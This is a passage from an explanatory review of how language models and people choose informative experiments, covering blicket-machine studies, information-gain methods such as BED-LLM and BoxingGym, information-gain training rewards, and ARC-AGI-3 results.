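2. Every remaining explanation gets the same weight, however strongly the model favored it.
3. The model chooses actions to eliminate as many explanations as possible.
4. The program removes explanations that the results contradict, and the model acts again.

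For tests with two results, this instruction agrees with expected information gain. Suppose eight explanations remain. A test that splits them four and four always eliminates four and gains 1 bit. A test that splits them one and seven might eliminate seven, but on average it eliminates only 1.75 and gains 0.54 bits.

With eight objects and enough starting hypotheses, GPT-4o did as well on conjunctive machines as on disjunctive ones. The model was not retrained, which suggests that much of the difficulty came from the hypotheses it considered at the start.

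### GPT-5 against adults

In *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* (June 2026), Samiei, Yiu and colleagues gave newer models and 102 adults a machine with four objects, two of which controlled it. The table shows how often the models and adults identified both the right objects and the right rule.

| Who tested the machine | Conjunctive | Disjunctive |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 34 of 51 | 48 of 51 |
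| GPT-5 | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| GPT-5-mini | 15 of 24 | 23 of 24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 of 24 | 19 of 24 |
| DeepSeek-reasoner | 8 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| o4-mini | 6 of 24 | 18 of 24 |
| DeepSeek-chat | 1 of 24 | 11 of 24 |

The 2025 finding that language models systematically fail on conjunctive rules no longer holds for the strongest model in this test, though it still holds for the weaker ones. GPT-5 was no longer OpenAI's newest model by then.

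Samiei and colleagues describe GPT-5 as close to the adults, but on conjunctive machines it succeeded 92% of the time, compared with 67% for the adults. They also report that even strong models remained below the "top" humans. That comparison means little, because the researchers picked those participants for having got everything right. However, the 24 runs are weaker evidence than 24 separate problems would be, because they covered only six pairs of objects, four times each, with the models' randomness turned down.

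The study also measured information gain. Four objects and two rules make 32 possible explanations, and a test that cuts the number from N to N′ gains log₂(N/N′) bits. Anyone who narrows the 32 explanations to one gains 5 bits in total, however many tests they run. Adults averaged 9.6 tests on conjunctive machines and 6.4 on disjunctive ones. Those who solved the conjunctive machines averaged 11.2 tests, so those who failed averaged only about six, and many of them probably stopped too soon.

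Conjunctive machines take longer, even though four tests can identify the pair of blickets under either rule. Putting each object alone on a disjunctive machine identifies the pair. A conjunctive machine needs both blickets, so it turns off when either is removed, and removing each object in turn from the full set identifies them. But people tend to start with single objects, which never turn on a conjunctive machine.

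Trying each object alone and then, if nothing happens, removing each in turn from the full machine takes at most eight tests. GPT-5 averaged 10.4 on the conjunctive machines it solved. It was accurate but not especially efficient, unless it was also checking for other kinds of rule, as the children did. The adults may also have had other rules in mind, since they weren't told explicitly that only two were possible until they had finished testing.

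Adults did best when they chose the tests and saw the results, identifying the conjunctive blickets 69% of the time. A second group watched the same tests and results without choosing anything and was right 45% of the time. A third group proposed tests but saw the results of another participant's tests instead, and was right only 12% of the time.

### Letting a program pick the test

A language model can also leave the choice of experiment to a separate calculation. Piriyakulkij, Langenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Doing Experiments and Revising Rules with Natural Language and Probabilistic Reasoning*, built a system that works as follows:

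1. GPT-4 Turbo proposes a small set of rules in words, such as "the machine needs the cube and the ball".
2. The program weights each rule by how well it explains the results so far, with a mild preference for rules that use fewer words.
3. A language model suggests experiments that would support or refute the rules.
4. GPT-3.5 translates each rule into code, which predicts the result of each suggested experiment.
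5. The program calculates each experiment's expected information gain under the weighted rules, and carries out the best one.
6. The language model rewrites the rules that fit the new result worst, and the cycle starts again.

Suppose the possible rules are "the cube lights the machine", with weight 0.4, "the ball lights it" (0.1), "either lights it" (0.2) and "both are needed" (0.3). Testing the cube alone lights the machine with probability 0.6 and gains 0.97 bits. Testing the ball alone gains 0.88 bits and testing both together gains nothing, so the program tests the cube alone.

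The rewriting step can help when the true explanation is missing from the agent's list, because the language model can write a new rule when the old ones stop fitting the data. A program that weighs a fixed set of causal graphs cannot add a new one.

The main test was Zendo, a game in which players build arrangements of colored blocks to discover a hidden rule. After seven experiments, the system predicted whether eight new arrangements followed the rule. Random guessing would get 4 right on average, and people averaged 5.26.

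| How the system chose experiments | Score out of 8 |
|---|---|
| The language model chose | 4.72 |
| At random | 5.84 |
| Highest information gain among ten suggestions from the language model | 6.55 |
| Highest information gain among ten random suggestions | 6.55 |

The language model was useful for proposing rules but chose worse experiments than a random generator did. The program did equally well when the model's suggested experiments were replaced with random ones. These findings concern models from 2024, and GPT-5's results on the blicket task cast doubt on whether they hold for current models.

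*BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar method to Twenty Questions. The questions are not interventions, but the calculation is the same. The program collects possible targets from the language model, removes any that contradict earlier replies, gives the rest equal weight, and asks the question with the highest expected information gain. The table shows the percentage of the 100 targets in each category that GPT-4o found.

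| Method | Animals | Celebrities | Things |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o makes up each question | 45 | 45 | 34 |
| GPT-4o picks the most informative question from a list | 70 | 50 | 42 |
| Program picks the question with the least predictable reply | 88 | 64 | 49 |
| Program picks the highest expected information gain | 93 | 86 | 64 |
| The same, without removing contradicted answers | 25 | 52 | 19 |

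The third and fourth rows differ because some replies would stay unpredictable even if the program knew the answer. In an example from the paper, the program asks whether a mystery person prefers thrash metal to death metal. The reply has 0.89 bits of uncertainty, but 0.88 bits would remain even for someone who knew who the person was, so the question provides only 0.01 bits of information about the person's identity.

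The last row shows that the calculation depends on how accurate the underlying beliefs are. GPT-4o often proposed answers that earlier replies had ruled out. When those answers were left in, choosing questions by information gain did worse than unaided questions on two of the three sets.

### Measuring the quality of experiments

An agent's success rate depends on both choosing good experiments and drawing the right conclusions from them. Gandhi, Li and colleagues (2025) measured the choice of experiments separately in *BoxingGym*, a set of ten simulated scientific problems, such as finding the source of a signal or modeling how predators and prey affect each other's numbers. For each experiment a model chose, they calculated how far its expected information gain fell short of the best of 100 random experiments.

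GPT-4o had the smallest shortfall of the six models tested. Qwen-32B predicted well on some problems even though its experiments were less informative. After ten experiments, models often predicted better if they had not been told what they were studying. A model told that it was measuring a signal, for instance, might assume that the signal faded evenly around a central point and keep that assumption despite the results.

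These scores predate the current models, and *BoxingGym* includes two questionable tests of causal discovery in which a language model plays the human participants. *Model Discovery Agent* (2026), which combines Bayesian experiment design with models that a language model writes as code, omits both on the grounds that they test the simulated participants' preferences rather than a mechanism.

### Information gain as a training reward

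All these systems use information gain to guide or evaluate an agent, but not to train it. MAGELLAN's language-model agent chose its practice goals based on learning progress. *Information Gain-based Policy Optimization* (2025), by Wang, Dai and colleagues, includes a form of information gain in the reward. According to *A²TGPO* (2026), the agent earns a reward at each turn for the change in the probability it gives to the correct answer, and a separate reward for its final result.

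*CIGPO* (2026) uses a logarithmic version for agents that read evidence to answer questions. If y* is the correct answer and q the question, the reward for turn t is

rₜ = log p(y* | q, evidence up to turn t) − log p(y* | q, evidence before turn t)

A frozen copy of the model supplies the probabilities, so the reward for the same evidence does not change during training. These rewards telescope, as rewards for entropy reduction do.

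The average of this reward under a Bayesian agent's own probabilities equals its expected information gain. The reward differs from one for reducing entropy when the agent is wrong. An agent that became certain of a false explanation of the two-lever box would earn 2 bits for reducing its entropy, but under this reward it would receive a large penalty because its probability for the correct answer would have dropped towards zero.

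That protection depends on the trainer already knowing the answer, so the reward is useless for an experiment whose outcome nobody knows. A designer could train an agent on simulated blicket machines with known wiring and hope that its good habits carry over to unfamiliar machines. The published methods mostly concern finding and reading information. *Information Gain-based Rollout Policy Optimization* (2026), for example, uses increases in the probability of the correct answer to choose which lines of search to extend during training.

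*InfoPO* (2026) calculates its information reward by comparing the probability of the agent's next action with and without the feedback the agent has just received, so it does not need the correct answer. But feedback can change an action without teaching the agent anything. For example, an agent that tossed a coin to decide which lever to pull would earn 1 bit per toss. *InfoPO* also rewards the agent for completing the task, which should discourage such behavior.

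### Unfamiliar games

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) tests exploration more broadly. An agent enters a simple grid game without instructions and has to discover the controls, rules and goal by acting. The score compares the number of actions it takes on each level with a human baseline, so every wasted experiment lowers it.

Scores have changed quickly. On the 2025 preview, leading models scored 0% and people 100%, according to *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025). *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) gives these results for the 25 public games, as of July 2026:

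| System | Score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol alone | 13.3% |
| GPT-5.5 with added software | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.6-sol with added software | 85.1% |

The added software gives the agents a memory and has them build a working model of the game as a program. Agents must state what they expect to happen with each batch of actions they submit, so every batch tests their current model. As in Zendo, the procedure around the language model made a large difference. However, the comparison does not separate the effect of stating predictions from that of the memory, and developers can study public games in advance.

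The score also counts all actions the same, whether the agent was investigating the rules or carrying out a plan. An agent could therefore do well either by choosing informative tests or by guessing the rules from similar games and testing very little.
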